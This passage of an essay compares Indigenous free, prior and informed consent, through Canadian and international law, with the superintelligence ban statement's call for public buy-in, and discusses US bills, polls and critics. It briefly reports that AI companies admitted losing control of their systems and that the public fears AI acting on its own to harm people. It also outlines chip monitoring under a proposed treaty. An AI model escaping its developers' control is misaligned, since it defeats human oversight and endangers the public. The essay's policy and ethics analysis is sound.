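The Expert Mechanism supports a people's right to say no but avoids calling it a veto. It expects a refusal to convince the other party that going ahead is too risky. A state that proceeds anyway enters what the Expert Mechanism calls "a legal grey area", where courts and other bodies may review the decision. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary corporate initiative, tells its member companies not to proceed after a people has withheld consent.

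Anaya also regrets that so much of the debate has been about vetoes. One objection to the word "veto" is that it suggests blocking a project once, at the end of the process, when FPIC is supposed to shape the project from the start. For example, a people that dislikes one route for a road may propose another.

The word also suggests a power that nobody can override, but few legal rights are like that. A homeowner may refuse to sell for any reason or none. If the state needs the land for a railway, it can usually take the house if it follows the law, shows a public need and pays. Even so, the homeowner has more than a right to be consulted about a sale. Australia's delegate raised the same kind of power in 2007, when he told the Assembly that Australian law allows the compulsory purchase of native title with compensation.

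A homeowner whose house is taken can use the compensation to buy another, but the Expert Mechanism points out that it may be impossible to put a price on damage to a sacred site or a cultural practice. This is a reason to make an Indigenous people's refusal harder to override than a homeowner's.

Rejecting the word "veto" can also be a way to avoid seeking consent. At a hearing in 2022, the state corporation Atomic Energy of Canada called FPIC the foundation for its work on a nuclear waste site. It then said it would not seek consent, because FPIC "neither confers a veto nor requires unanimity". That description of FPIC may well be correct, but it doesn't justify the corporation's decision, because a state that can override a refusal in rare cases must still ask for consent.

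### What a state must show to go ahead without consent

Article 46 of the Declaration sets the conditions for limiting any of the rights in it. A limit must be set by law, respect international human rights obligations and not discriminate. It must also be strictly necessary, either to secure the rights and freedoms of others or to meet "the just and most compelling requirements of a democratic society".

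The Expert Mechanism puts the burden of proof on the state. It also quotes a later article by Anaya and the legal scholar Sergio Puig, who argue that a "mere commercial purpose", private gain or raising revenue cannot be a valid public objective. A state that meets the conditions still owes the Indigenous people an impact assessment, measures to reduce the damage, compensation and a share of the benefits. The people should be able to challenge the decision before a court or another reviewing body.

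The most detailed national test comes from *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2014. The court recognised that the Tsilhqot'in held Aboriginal title to part of their territory. Aboriginal title is a collective right to ancestral land, and it includes control over how others use the land. A government that wants to use such land needs the holders' consent. If they refuse, it can proceed only by justifying itself under section 35 of the constitution, which protects Aboriginal and treaty rights. It has to show three things:

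1. It consulted the title holders and, where appropriate, accommodated their concerns.
2. It has a "compelling and substantial" objective, judged from the Indigenous group's perspective as well as the wider public's.
3. Its action is consistent with the Crown's fiduciary duty, meaning the state's duty to act in the group's interest. The action must not substantially deprive future generations of the benefit of the land. It must also be proportionate, so it has to serve the objective, intrude on the right as little as possible, and do enough good to outweigh the harm.

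If the valley's people in the dam example had proved their title, the government could pass the first step by negotiating seriously with their assembly. It might pass the second if the country were short of electricity and the valley stood to gain from the supply. It would almost certainly fail the third, because the reservoir would leave future generations unable to farm the flooded land.

The referendum result is not part of this test. Six million votes are evidence that the dam is popular, but not that the country needs it or that no other site would do. A larger majority would add little. Under *Tsilhqot'in*, the people's refusal is not a veto, but it can still defeat a project that most of the country wants.

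Canadian law accepts a wider range of objectives than Anaya and Puig would like. The Supreme Court has said that an appeal to the "public interest" is too vague, but in *Delgamuukw* (1997) it accepted that mining, forestry, hydroelectric power and general economic development could justify an infringement. The Federal Court observed in 2025 that article 46 appears stricter than the Canadian test, but thought the two were closer than they first seemed.

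A more serious limitation is that the consent requirement applies only once a people has established its title. Until then, the government has a duty to consult the people but can still decide against them. What the duty requires depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. For a weak claim or a minor harm, the government may only have to give notice, share information and discuss the people's concerns. For a strong claim and a grave harm, it may have to give the people a formal part in the process and explain in writing how their concerns affected the decision.

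### The nuclear waste site at Chalk River

Chalk River is a nuclear research site on the Ottawa River in Ontario. The Canadian government took the land in the 1940s, although the Algonquin had never ceded it. In 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the federal regulator, approved a landfill there for low-level radioactive waste. Kebaowek First Nation, an Algonquin community, challenged the approval and relied on article 29 of the Declaration. ("First Nation" is the usual Canadian term for an Indigenous nation or community that is neither Inuit nor Métis.)

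The commission had refused to apply the Declaration because, it said, a regulator has no power to decide how to bring it into Canadian law. The Federal Court ruled in 2025 that this was a mistake. The court also criticised the commission for holding hearings far from the community and for arbitrarily limiting oral submissions, after Kebaowek had complained that ten minutes was too short. It ordered further consultation.

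Kebaowek's win was modest. Storing hazardous material is one of the few cases in which the Declaration requires consent outright, yet the Federal Court described FPIC as "a right to a robust process" with no guaranteed outcome. The court also seems to have read *Saramaka* as weaker than it is. The Inter-American Court held that Suriname had a duty to obtain consent for large projects, but the Federal Court took the case to suggest that consent may be required in some circumstances.

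A full power of refusal would have raised a difficulty here, because the Algonquin communities disagreed. Two of them, Kitigan Zibi and Pikwàkanagàn, had consented to the landfill. The court thought the relevant rights belonged to the Algonquin Nation as a whole and called Kebaowek "but one voice" among those speaking for it. Refusal would also have had a drawback, because some of the waste is already at Chalk River in storage that falls short of modern standards, and the landfill is meant to contain it better.

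On 16 October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously sided with the commission. Mach (2026) reported in *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* that Justice Wyman Webb held that the 2021 act does not put the Declaration's articles into effect immediately but provides a framework for doing so later. Parliament has to resolve any conflict between Canadian law and the Declaration in consultation with Indigenous peoples, and until it does, the commission can rely on the existing duty to consult.

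This is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2024 statement that the act incorporated the Declaration into Canada's "positive law", meaning the law in force. Lara Koerner-Yeo, one of Kebaowek's lawyers, asked what incorporation amounts to if none of the articles takes effect. She noted that the commission may still consider the Declaration under the ruling but no longer has to. By mid-November Kebaowek had turned to the Supreme Court, according to a headline in the weekly digest of First Peoples Law (2026).

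Legal protection for endangered species has so far done more to delay the landfill. Persaud's *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* describes a separate 2026 case in which the same appeal court found that the environment minister had not properly justified a permit under species-at-risk law, and sent the permit back for a new decision.

### British Columbia's Declaration Act

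British Columbia passed its own Declaration Act in 2019. The Gitxaala Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation used it to challenge the province's online system for registering mineral claims, which they said breached their right to consultation. A trial judge agreed in 2023 that the province had a duty to consult them, but found that the act had not made the Declaration part of provincial law. In 2025 the British Columbia Court of Appeal held that the act did bring the Declaration into provincial law "with immediate legal effect".

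In early 2026 the law firm Torys (2026) reported that courts had found FPIC to be part of both federal and provincial law, without the need for further legislation. By December the federal ruling had been overturned and the provincial one, in the Gitxaala case, was under appeal. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for Gitxaala lists the attorneys general of four other provinces, a mining exploration association, Amnesty International, Kebaowek and more than a dozen other First Nations and Indigenous organisations.

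The Supreme Court may never answer the question in that case. British Columbia's new Conservative government plans to repeal the Declaration Act. Powless (2026) reported in *B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case until after spring* that the new attorney general, Caroline Elliott, has asked the court to postpone the hearing until after the government's first legislative session. Elliott argues that repeal would make the issues in the appeal moot.

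Nine First Nations have also brought eight court challenges to the federal government's decision to list the Pacific Link pipeline as a project in the national interest, according to NetNewsLedger's *Pacific Link Pipeline Faces Eight Federal Court Challenges from First Nations* (2026).

The threat to the Declaration Act shows that a consent right is vulnerable when it depends on ordinary legislation. FPIC is supposed to protect a people from decisions that the majority makes for it, but a majority in the legislature can repeal the statute. The *Tsilhqot'in* test would still apply after a repeal because it is based on section 35, which is part of the constitution and much harder to remove, but it requires consent only for land to which a people has established title.

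## What public buy-in for superintelligence asks of a majority

In British Columbia, a legislative majority may take away a consent right that protects Indigenous peoples. Under the second condition of the Statement on Superintelligence, the majority is instead the one giving consent, because the few companies trying to build the technology need the public's agreement.

"Buy-in" is an odd word for public consent, because managers often seek buy-in from their staff for a plan they have already chosen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, remembers hearing at the company that it had to "sell the public" on human-level AI, or people would be angry and refuse to let it be built. Mowshowitz quotes the remark approvingly. A good enough sales campaign would produce a kind of buy-in, but presumably not the kind the signatories meant.

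### Whom the condition restrains

In the dam referendum, six million votes were enough to get the dam built, but votes alone would not be enough to lift a ban on superintelligence, because the scientists would have to be satisfied too. Lifting the ban would allow companies to build superintelligence without requiring them to.

Under the buy-in condition, a majority can refuse superintelligence but can't get it built just by voting yes. The valley's assembly has the same limited power, but its refusal protects 5,000 voters from a country of ten million, while the buy-in condition protects a whole public from a handful of developers.

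Americans seem to want a check of this kind. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 3 per cent had a lot.

Requiring public buy-in for superintelligence does not protect people who still object after the majority has accepted it. They have had their say, and the result binds them like everyone else.

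### Who would decide that the public had agreed

If buy-in means favourable polls, the pollster decides who the public is by choosing whom to sample, and only the firm that produced the result certifies it. The Future of Life Institute published its own survey while campaigning for the ban, and an AI company could just as easily pay for one with questions worded in its favour. Opinion can also change quickly, as it did when support for the Maunakea telescope among Native Hawaiians fell by 45 points in eighteen months. Temporary support in the polls is a poor reason to allow superintelligence if nobody can undo it.

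A vote of legislators is much easier to certify, because parliaments already record their votes. The public then means a country's electorate, acting through its representatives. But legislators win their seats on dozens of issues and may ignore the public on this one. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of adults favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Congress had so far done little to rein in the industry. A Senate vote of 51 to 49 might lawfully end a ban, but few people would call it strong public buy-in.

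A referendum would put the question to every eligible voter, and election officials would certify the count. It would still leave out children, who will live with the result longest, and everyone in other countries. The United States, which has the best-known AI developers, has never held a national referendum and would have to create a procedure for one.

"Strong" public buy-in could mean approval by a supermajority, such as two-thirds, or it could describe how firmly people hold their view. The two can differ widely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 38 per cent were very concerned. Similarly, public approval could meet a two-thirds threshold without much conviction behind it.

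A referendum fits the words "strong public buy-in" best, especially one that needs more than a bare majority. The politicians who have tried to turn the Statement into law have relied on legislators and officials instead.

### How a ban would end under existing proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders came closest to using the phrase in legislation. In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) published a draft bill that quoted the Statement, including the buy-in clause, in its findings. The bill he introduced, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* lists some of the subjects that law would have to cover, including job losses and government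 approval of AI products. The public would take part in lifting the moratorium only through its representatives.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It has two parts that end in different ways.

The ban on superintelligence is permanent, and the act sets no condition of scientific or public agreement for lifting it. A later majority in Congress could still repeal the act, without having to show that scientists or the public agreed.

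The other part is a temporary pause on advanced AI, which the bill's summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that they would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. A board of experts would advise the department. Officials would therefore decide when the pause ended, based on safety rather than public opinion.

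This is in tension with Sanders's case for the bill. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his office, he argued that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". The bill would let Americans determine that future by electing Congress. For the rest of the world, it would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

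Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also covers more than the Statement does. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Statement defines superintelligence more narrowly, as a system that outperforms all humans at essentially everything. A strict regulator might apply the bill's definition to models that people already use.

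The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, opposes the Sanders-Casar bill because its ban is permanent and the United States would be acting alone. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he says a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it do what its makers intend.

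The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, has published a more detailed design. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present it as one way the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, and inspectors would monitor the specialised chips that large runs need. It would last until the risks had been dealt with, potentially for decades.

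The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues want few parties to be able to change the terms, because that keeps the agreement flexible. They quote both of the Statement's conditions but design the agreement around safety. That is understandable in a plan meant to prevent extinction, and a council of many governments might respond too slowly to new technology. Still, a small council could decide without asking anyone else that the danger had passed.

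### What Americans have told pollsters

The most relevant poll is still the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), which accompanied the Statement. It surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo, which the institute described as fast, unregulated development.

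In the press release by Hardin, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result. Someone who doesn't support fast, unregulated development may still want development of some kind, or have no opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe, so many people must have agreed with both. Campaigners who want to stop development and companies that want to continue it under regulation could therefore both cite this survey as support.

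Most respondents also expected someone to build superhuman AI eventually. That isn't buy-in either, since people can expect a thing they would vote against.

Pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, after several AI companies had admitted losing control of their own systems. Their questions differed enough that the results don't form a trend:

- Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported 68 per cent support for the bill among US voters. The result came out on 10 September, nearly two weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, so the voters were judging a description of it. The bill also combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and some people may have wanted only one of them.
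- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although many were optimistic about scientific advances.
- Quinnipiac offered adults four views on what US companies should do. Thirty per cent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent chose slowing down.
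- The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September, as reported by Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight per cent opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

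In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The poll measured views on the pace of AI in general, so a person could answer "too fast" and still want superintelligence in thirty years. The Future of Life Institute's figure is also 64 per cent, but it measures something different.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in AP-NORC's polling, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans chose "too fast," and that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. So a national majority for slowing down would include a large part of both parties. If that majority later changed its mind, the people still objecting might be spread across parties and regions.

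### Whether a majority would ever say yes

Nearly all of these questions are about stopping or slowing AI, while the buy-in condition is about whether to let superintelligence go ahead after scientists have agreed that it is safe. None of the headline results directly measures support for that, but the Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent provides some indirect evidence.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks the figure down into 30 per cent of adults who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and 34 per cent who thought it should be developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Both groups oppose developing it now, but if scientists announced that they were satisfied on both conditions, the second group would accept development and the first would still oppose it.

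Suppose that day came and nobody had changed their mind. The 30 per cent would still refuse, leaving at most 70 per cent to say yes. A majority would require the 34 per cent who had asked for safety plus another 17 points from the 36 per cent of adults in neither group, which looks achievable. A two-thirds threshold would require nearly all of those other adults, and a three-quarters threshold could not be met however they voted. The Statement doesn't specify a threshold, and that choice could decide the outcome.

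Even this may overstate support, because someone who says that superintelligence should wait for proof of safety hasn't promised to vote for it afterwards. A truck driver might accept the scientists' verdict that it is safe and still vote no to keep his job. But a convincing verdict from scientists who had spent years warning about the danger could win over some people who now say "never".

The same split helps to explain the argument over the Sanders bill. A permanent ban suits the 30 per cent, while the Statement's conditional ban, or the temporary pause that Marcus would consider, is closer to the view of the 34 per cent. The bill's 68 per cent support is more than double the share who told the Future of Life Institute "never". Opinion may have hardened in the year between the two polls, but many of the bill's supporters probably cared more about the pause than about the word "permanent".

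### An American majority or a world majority

All of these polls were of Americans, who are about 4 per cent of humanity. If the public means everyone in the world, Americans would have about the same share of the vote as Indigenous people had in Australia's Voice referendum.

If every American and 40 per cent of everyone else approved of superintelligence, it would have only about 42 per cent support worldwide. If every American refused and 55 per cent of everyone else approved, it would pass with about 53 per cent, against the wishes of an entire country.

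The case for a world majority is that the effects of superintelligence would cross borders. If it could kill everyone, as many signatories fear, a farmer in Kenya has as much at stake as a voter in Ohio. Poorer countries might want it more if they expected it to bring medicine and growth that they lack, so the world as a whole might be less wary than the United States.

A national majority is easier to establish than a global one. Countries have electoral rolls, courts and officials who can count votes, and they can enforce the result against companies on their own territory. Nobody keeps a world electoral roll, and many governments would not allow a free vote on anything. The UN General Assembly could vote, but it gives Tuvalu the same vote as India, so a majority of states need not represent a majority of people.

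If each country decides for itself, a refusal may not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If ten countries could build superintelligence and nine of them voted against it, the tenth could still build it and so decide for all of them.

An agreement between the United States and China would solve much of that problem, but the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people. The essay *The perpetual technological cage* warns that they might build superintelligence themselves and use force to stop anyone else from doing so. It argues that this would be worse than limits on nuclear weapons, which restrict only "the means of destruction", because a monopoly on superintelligence would restrict invention. Other countries could then be permanently shut out of technological progress.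 Majorities in both countries might approve of this even though the other four-fifths of humanity had no say.

A national majority is a reasonable test of whether a government may lift its own ban, but it is a weak basis for claiming that humanity has consented.

### Dean Ball's objection that no workable form exists

Ball complains that nobody would enjoy signing a concrete version of the Statement, because of a dilemma that Mowshowitz sets out. Somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless global coordination prevents it, but the body that prevents it would need enormous power, which Ball thinks would be dangerous too.

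Ball was less bothered by the ban than by the conditions for lifting it. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the text had just called for never building superintelligence. He worried that a ban lasting "until proven safe" would leave no practical way to carry on the research that might prove superintelligence safe. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the conditions were there to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban too. Marcus's reaction to the Sanders bill suggests that dropping the conditions does lose some supporters.

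The replies to Ball mostly concerned safety and enforcement. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that vague statements let people learn that others share their concern and then work out a plan. He also asked why even Ball's version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing. Another participant, Simeon, pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without creating an all-powerful authority. Tegmark drew a comparison with child labour, and Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out.

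Ball is right about that. A labour inspector can visit a factory and see children working, while a secret training run could be anywhere with enough chips. Scher and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that inspectors could track the chips because they are expensive, specialised and used by the thousand. But Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI could make their scheme less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

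The public condition is easier to put into practice than the safety condition. A government could set the approval threshold, the electorate and the ballot question by law, and some countries hold referendums routinely. Opponents would fight over each of those choices, but such disputes are familiar.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post raised a different objection, asking whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever had strong public buy-in. Probably few had it in advance. But each person could choose whether to buy a phone, and those who disliked phones could mostly do without them. Nobody could individually accept or decline superintelligence, so the lack of a vote on phones is a weak argument against a vote on superintelligence.

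### Andy Masley's objection that majorities suppress minorities

Even a workable vote might be unjust. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land and build a mosque. If the town votes on everything that gets built, they will probably lose, because most of their neighbours believe the mosque would teach a false religion.

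Masley uses the term "homogenizing democracy" for democracy in which the majority imposes its values on everyone. He contrasts it with pluralist democracy, which gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed and stops them from forcing one way of life on each other. He sees homogenizing democracy in campaigns against data centres. Campaigners say nobody is asking for the centres, but about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. Masley thinks that if half the country hates a product and a quarter likes it, the quarter should still be able to have it.

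He is also unimpressed by appeals to the world's majority, arguing that the average person has ugly prejudices against many other people. He has no interest in what the Taliban think a chatbot's values should be.

But Masley's examples are ordinary products and buildings, and he makes an exception for large risks. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and that to address AI risks they may demand interventions he would not normally accept. He also jokes that he will "circle back with the Taliban" if AI ever comes to run all of society. Many signatories fear roughly that outcome from superintelligence, so the buy-in condition is probably legitimate on his own account.

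The exception depends on keeping the ban narrow. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as restricting only work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence and leaving ordinary AI alone. Under that reading, the quarter of Americans who use chatbots every day lose nothing they have now. The Sanders bill is more exposed to Masley's objection because it defines superintelligence very broadly and its pause covers advanced systems that might threaten no one. A majority that disliked chatbots could use such a law to take them away from people who find them useful.

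Masley's argument also applies to a majority that approves superintelligence. In the town, the Catholics can leave the mosque alone and go on living as Catholics. If the town voted to make everyone attend Mass, the Muslims would have no such option, and Masley would regard that as a much worse abuse of democracy. People who reject superintelligence might be in the same position after a successful referendum, since they would have to live in the world that superintelligence created. Masley wants pluralist democracy to give people "veto points" over how they are governed, but he doesn't discuss whether these dissenters should have one.

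## The argument that the comparison misreads Indigenous consent

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) lets 5,000 people in a valley refuse what six million voters want, whereas public buy-in would let the six million decide. Anyone who cites FPIC in support of buy-in therefore seems to be citing an argument against it.

Written out as an argument, the objection has three premises:

1. FPIC exists to protect distinct peoples from decisions made by national majorities.
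2. Public buy-in asks a majority to decide.
3. A norm lends authority only to cases that share its purpose.

If all three are true, FPIC lends no authority to public buy-in. This argument appears to be unpublished, probably because nobody has defended the comparison.

### Protection from majorities or from outsiders

If a general seized power in the country with the dam, dissolved parliament and ordered the valley flooded, no majority would have approved the flooding. The valley's people could still invoke articles 10 and 32 of the Declaration, because both restrain the state however it reaches its decisions.

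So premise 1 is too narrow. On the self-determination account of FPIC, the wrong is rule imposed from outside, whoever imposes it. Most nations that claimed self-determination against colonial rule were majorities in their own countries. Barume (2025), in *Recognition of Indigenous Peoples*, names conquest, colonisation and the drawing of present state borders as the ways Indigenous peoples lost self-determination. None of these requires a vote. In parts of Africa, dominant neighbouring groups took the land of hunter-gatherers and herders, which outsiders regarded as empty.

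A more accurate premise would be that FPIC protects distinct peoples from decisions that outsiders impose, and that a national majority is one kind of outsider. If so, measuring buy-in by majority vote conflicts with FPIC only when the majority comes from outside the people affected. That would be true for many people. Kenyans would be outsiders to an American vote for superintelligence, and the Navajo Nation could say that other Americans had no authority to answer for it. An ordinary American who voted no and lost couldn't make the same complaint, because the majority came from his own people.

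### Where the public stands

Premise 2 is true on most readings of buy-in, but it does not account for who is asking for the majority's approval. In 2009 Anaya warned that government programmes can fail from the start without "the buy-in of indigenous peoples", even when meant to help them. His point there was practical, and buy-in in this sense is weaker than consent, but it comes from the people the plan affects.

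Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, describes the public as being in the same position. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he says in Hardin's press release.

In a variant of the dam example, a foreign company wants to build a reservoir that would flood the whole country, so all ten million voters live in the affected area. If six million accept the company's offer and four million reject it, the affected people has decided by majority, as the valley's assembly was free to do in the original example. The four million may have a serious grievance, but FPIC doesn't cover it, just as it doesn't cover the objection of the woman who opposes a mine that her people has accepted.

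The objection therefore rests on a confusion between a majority within the affected people and a majority outside it. This reply works only if the voters are the people whose homes would flood.

### Humanity as the people whose home is entered

For superintelligence, the only public that fits is everyone. The reply is strongest if humanity is treated as the people whose consent is needed, and a few companies want to bring superintelligence into its only home. Nobody could move away to avoid the effects. Yuval Noah Harari, whom Hardin quotes, thinks superintelligence would probably break "the very operating system of human civilization", which resembles the survival account's fear for a people that loses its land. If a state needs consent to relocate 5,000 people, it would be strange for a company to need none to upend the lives of eight billion.

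One difficulty is that the developers are human too. If a member of the valley's people wanted to build a mill on common land, her people would deal with her under their own rules, and FPIC wouldn't apply. On this view, an AI company that obeys the law needs no further permission.

Robert Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, argues for a similar view about medical research. In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026), he asks whether researchers need a community's permission in the way they need a patient's, and he considers two reasons to think they do.

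Research can put bystanders at risk, as when a trial deliberately infects volunteers with a disease that might spread. But if every bystander could refuse, a single refusal would stop the trial. Research would become impossible, since almost any trial burdens somebody, even if the burden is as minor as scarcer parking. Steel concludes that people have no general right to refuse every risk. He gives the example of his own driving, which imposes a tiny risk of death on each pedestrian he passes but doesn't require their consent.

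The other reason is that a community should decide what happens in its own backyards. Steel agrees, but thinks a democratic community already does this by making laws. Researchers who follow those laws have the community's permission, and further engagement can improve the quality of that permission but isn't necessary for it.

If the same were true of AI, buy-in would be unnecessary in any democracy where superintelligence was legal. But Steel's everyday examples, such as the risk to a pedestrian, involve small risks, which are a poor guide to a risk of human extinction. Obeying a law also shows permission only from the people who can change it, so a company in California that obeys American law may have permission from Americans but not from Kenyans.

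Steel makes an exception for communities whose state is thoroughly illegitimate, where researchers may need to seek consent directly. The world has no government, so humanity might fall under this exception, but then someone would have to be able to consent on humanity's behalf.

The main weakness of the reply is that a people gives free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) through its own institutions, and humanity has no common institution that could say yes or no. Aguirre complains that nobody asked humanity, then adds "We did", but his institute had surveyed 2,000 adults in the United States. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Truthdig, quotes an AI insider's old pledge to let people "elect representatives to a new governance board" and complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have never even asked people whether they want chatbots.

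The lack of an institution does not necessarily rule out consent. Anaya accepts that Indigenous peoples may have to develop or revise their institutions before a consultation, and the Expert Mechanism wants states to help rebuild those that colonialism undermined. But these peoples already had a shared history and ways of making decisions. Even so, *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review, notes that people dispute what makes up a community and who can represent it. Humanity has never governed itself as one body, so it would have to build an institution from nothing.

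*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies" for decisions about personal data, in which a small panel of the public deliberates and then gives or refuses consent for everyone. Seeking consent to superintelligence might start with a similar world assembly, but somebody would have to authorise it. The Expert Mechanism warns states to check that bodies claiming to speak for an Indigenous people actually have that people's mandate.

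*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) starts from individuals instead. It studies mathematical rules that take what each person finds acceptable and work out what society should accept. In principle, anyone could apply such a rule to the whole world without a world parliament. But someone still has to choose the rule, and the level of support it requires depends on the setting. The paper suggests that 90 per cent might be right in one case and 40 per cent in another. Anaya says that the people consulted should agree to the consultation procedure itself. By that standard, humanity would also need a way to agree on which rule to use.

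Until humanity has a representative institution, nobody can consent on its behalf. If humanity's silence counted as refusal, as it can for peoples in voluntary isolation, the Statement's conditional ban would become permanent in practice.

Research ethics suggests another possibility. Steel quotes a report on proposed trials that would infect volunteers with Zika. The report held that risks to bystanders who can't consent must be "near-zero". If that rule applied to superintelligence, whether it could be developed would depend only on the Statement's safety condition, and the public condition would have no effect.

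Steel also compares a community without legitimate institutions to an incapacitated patient, for whom others sometimes have to decide. Doctors may operate on an unconscious accident victim because waiting would kill him. An AI company that wanted to act for humanity on these grounds would have to show that humanity couldn't wait, and the company would profit if people accepted that conclusion.

### Borrowing the procedure without the people

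Campaigners might want only FPIC's rules against pressure, late consultation and poor information, not its authority. Those rules would improve almost any important decision.

Human rights workers already apply these rules widely. Amnesty International's *Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2025), a guide for researchers, distinguishes between informing people, consulting them and obtaining their free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). It reserves FPIC mainly for Indigenous peoples. But its checks that people are free from bribery and threats, and have enough time and good information, also apply when a state consults anyone else.

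The rules for Indigenous consent would be demanding if applied to a referendum on superintelligence. The Expert Mechanism says a consultation must not restrict a people's access to existing services, so a government couldn't make benefits for displaced workers depend on a yes vote. Anaya wants states to pay for technical help without using the money to influence the decision, so a company couldn't fund the only experts voters heard from.

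Developers also couldn't treat their users as having already consented. Some people use chatbots because their employers expect it, and someone who asks a chatbot to correct a letter hasn't agreed to superintelligence.

FPIC begins at the design stage, so voters would need the chance to reject a design and ask for a different one. An ordinary yes-or-no ballot doesn't give them that chance.

Someone who accepts premise 3 can agree to all of this. The Expert Mechanism describes FPIC as a combination of three rights, to consultation, to participation, and to lands, territories and resources, and all three are required. It also repeats Anaya's view that consent is "not a freestanding device of legitimation". A public that adopts the rules gets a better referendum, but it lacks the land rights and the history of dispossession that give an Indigenous people's refusal much of its force. So premise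 3 still holds as a claim about authority, but it gives no reason to avoid copying the procedure.

Voters who want a say over superintelligence can also appeal directly to a general right of participation. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen the right to "take part in the conduct of public affairs", and the Expert Mechanism bases the participation part of FPIC on this article. The Declaration adapts the right to the circumstances of Indigenous peoples. A government might answer that voters already exercise the general right at elections.

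### Consent to something nobody can predict

The rule that consent must be informed is the hardest to transfer to advanced AI. An engineer who knows the height of a dam can work out which houses will flood. Anaya wants the state to provide this kind of information through environmental and social impact studies that show a project's "full expected consequences". Nobody could write an equivalent study for a system that outperforms every human at essentially everything, because its makers couldn't foresee much of what it would do.

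*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) discusses a version of this problem in ordinary AI products. If a system changes how it works over time, a user who accepts its terms can't know what she is agreeing to. The article calls this "radical ignorance" and accepts that it makes informed consent to some kinds of AI impossible. But people's consent seems to count in other parts of life where they are similarly ignorant. The article's explanation is that consent can be valid without being fully informed if institutions protect the person's autonomy.

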